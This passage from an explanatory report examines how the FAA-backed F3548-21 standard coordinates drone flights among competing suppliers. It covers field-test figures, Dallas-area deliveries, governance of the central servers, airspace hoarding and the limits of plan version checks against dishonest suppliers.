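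Most operators got a plan accepted on their first attempt, although one needed six. The FAA attributes the first-attempt acceptances partly to screens that showed operators everyone else's planned flights. Most later changes came from airspace restrictions or higher-priority flights, which the teams introduced to see how operators would respond.

| Measure | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
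| Operations checked for leaving their reserved airspace or time | 105 | 255 |
| Operations that did so unexpectedly | 5 (5%) | 34 (13%) |
| Time within which 95% of warnings reached other suppliers | 4.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Slowest warning | 272 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Average time to replan around a higher-priority flight | 74 seconds | 162 seconds |

The standard requires 95 percent of warnings to arrive within five seconds, so the Virginia and Texas team missed the target. A drone travelling at 20 metres per second covers almost 150 metres in 7.3 seconds. The slowest warnings may reflect errors in data collection or network delays. The FAA also cautions against treating the New York replanning times as typical. In Virginia and Texas, some suppliers' software could not change a plan in flight, so operators had to land their drones before replanning.

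The unexpected departures happened because drones drifted out of their airspace, operators ran over their time, and suppliers' software failed. Better screens and training should help with the first two problems, but not with the software failures.

The FAA concluded that the standard should be able to support several suppliers and operators at once but needed evaluation in everyday use. Participants expected operators to struggle to resolve conflicts by hand as traffic grew, and wanted suppliers to be able to negotiate with one another.

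### Deliveries around Dallas

Everyday use began around Dallas on 25 June 2024, when Wing and Manna Air Delivery flew in shared airspace, with ANRA as Manna's supplier. In July, the FAA authorized Wing and Zipline to make commercial deliveries in the same airspace, with the industry managing traffic under the agency's oversight. Butterworth-Hayes reports that by mid-2025 suppliers were coordinating flights in five states without any major safety incidents.

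The most detailed figures come from Flytrex, a delivery company that has regularly shared airspace with Wing since May 2025. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the two companies flew about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, in the suburbs of Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex says the system kept all the plans apart and there were no airspace conflicts.

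This shows that two competitors can use the system every day without arranging each flight by phone. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because the software keeps plans apart by design, and Flytrex did not report how many flights left their reserved airspace or how many plans would have overlapped without the system. Even if no drones collided, 8,000 flights are too few to show that collisions are very rare. By a standard statistical rule, that record would only suggest that the collision rate is unlikely to be above about 3 in 8,000, or one in 2,700.

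The United States still lacks a general rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA published its proposal, Part 108, in August 2025, and the law requires a final rule by 7 December 2026. On 3 December, the rule was still under a White House review that began in July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, with exceptions around airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened this part for comment in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. F3548-21 does little to fill these gaps, because it separates drones from a crewed flight only if someone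 has marked off that flight's airspace in advance.

### Who keeps the central powers

Each company keeps all five control powers over its own drones. A supplier cannot steer, stop or reprogram a competitor's drone, but it can prevent one from taking off by reserving the airspace first. Several central bodies also have some influence over who may fly.

The FAA decides which suppliers' services count as protection against collisions between drones. It reviews each one and issues a letter of acceptance. By November 2024 it had accepted Wing, Zipline, DroneUp and ANRA.

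The FAA also has authority over airspace restrictions. An authorized body enters a restriction as a block of airspace with a start and end time, and suppliers pass it on to operators. Operators are responsible for complying, much as California's geofencing messages depend on the manufacturer. In the New York test, one supplier reported receiving 111 restrictions although the team had issued 86, so suppliers' records may not always match.

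The industry runs the rest through two committees, one for operations and one for technology. Every supplier that has signed the governance agreement has representatives on them, and the FAA and NASA observe. New suppliers have 60 days to complete the entry process, with an automatic 30-day extension, and some have needed longer.

The operations committee also helps decide whose flights come first. *SDD v2.0 PRD*, Lamprecht's draft planning document for DroneUp's software, describes two priority levels that suppliers had to support by March 2026. An operator that wants high priority must justify it to the committee, and a high-priority flight may overlap with low-priority ones that are planned or already in the air. This makes sense for a police drone responding to an emergency. But committee members may be judging competitors' requests, so the FAA would be a better judge of disputed cases.

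An authorization server issues the digital credentials that suppliers need to exchange data. Whoever runs it could lock out a competitor by refusing to issue them. Someone who took over the server could probably also obtain credentials in another supplier's name and delete that supplier's plans, so that the registry would accept new flights through the same airspace. During the field test in Virginia and Texas, Wing flew drones and also provided the authorization server and the registry. The FAA found no problems with the server but recommended considering a neutral host in future to avoid a conflict of interest.

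### Reserving more sky than a drone needs

A company can also disadvantage its competitors without any special access, because the flight planned first normally has priority. For example, a drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 500 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. If its supplier reserves the whole route as one block, with a 10-second margin at each end, nobody else can cross any part of the route for 520 seconds. Dividing the route into ten 1-kilometre blocks with the same margins would close each block for only 70 seconds.

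ASTM intends suppliers to keep the blocks as small as safety allows, but this version of the standard doesn't require fair access. It only requires suppliers to log information that could help in writing such requirements later. A company could reserve popular routes early, or use needlessly large blocks, and force its competitors to wait. This may hardly matter with a few thousand flights a month, but it would become a valuable advantage in the skies above a crowded city.

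The logs could show whether a company regularly reserves far more airspace than its drones use. A simple remedy would be to charge for reserved space and time, or to cap the amount each operator may hold in advance. Either rule would need an exception for drones that need wide margins, such as light ones in strong wind.

### Plans, not motion

F3548-21 works by comparing flight plans, whereas the Hungarian drones steered around one another in flight. Operators and their equipment still have to avoid any unexpected drone.

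A drone becomes "nonconforming" if it leaves its reserved airspace, or if its supplier receives no position reports for too long, since the drone could then be anywhere nearby. The supplier adds blocks of airspace that cover where the drone might go and warns suppliers with flights in the area. These blocks may overlap those suppliers' plans, because the blocks are meant to describe what is happening. Other suppliers must plan new flights around them, but operators whose drones are already there have to decide for themselves what to do.

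If the drone returns to a plan without conflicts, its flight returns to normal. If it stays outside its plan for too long, or the operator loses control, the flight becomes "contingent" and can only end. When nobody knows where the drone is heading, the supplier may have to mark off everywhere it could still reach, so one lost drone could disrupt many other flights.

ASTM estimates that comparing plans makes midair collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate is calculated from assumptions and depends mostly on how many drones take part and how often they leave their airspace. If one in ten of the drones that a delivery drone might meet does not take part, and all are equally dangerous, the system can reduce the risk at most tenfold. A hundredfold reduction requires at least 99 percent to take part. Hobbyists' drones could therefore matter more to safety than further improvements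 to the registry.

### What the version check cannot prove

A correct version number shows that B's supplier has received a message about the current version of A's plan, but not that the message was accurate. A dishonest supplier could send the right number with the wrong blocks of airspace, and B would then plan a flight through A's real route. The registry could not detect this because it never had the exact blocks.

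B's supplier could also cheat by fetching A's details, ignoring them, and submitting an overlapping plan with all the right version numbers. The registry would accept this plan too, since it checks that the supplier knows about A's flight and relies on the supplier to avoid it. A's supplier might then notice the overlap when it learned of B's plan. Faulty software could cause either problem accidentally.

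The system therefore depends on honest participants and careful testing. Suppliers must pass automated tests before they join, but in 2023 the tests covered only some of the standard's requirements, and the FAA wanted them to cover all the relevant ones. The agency also planned to have a participant deliberately send bad data, to see how often others accepted messages with invalid signatures or credentials, but dropped this from the final test. Of the messages that needed a signature, 99 percent had one, and fewer than 0.1 percent of the signatures failed the check.

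Signatures would help investigators trace a false plan after a collision. The network could detect false plans earlier by comparing them with the positions drones broadcast in flight. This would reveal suppliers whose drones repeatedly appeared outside their stated airspace, whether the suppliers were lying or careless. The standard already includes a service that checks how well each operator keeps to its plans over time, but the FAA listed it among the gaps in implementation too.
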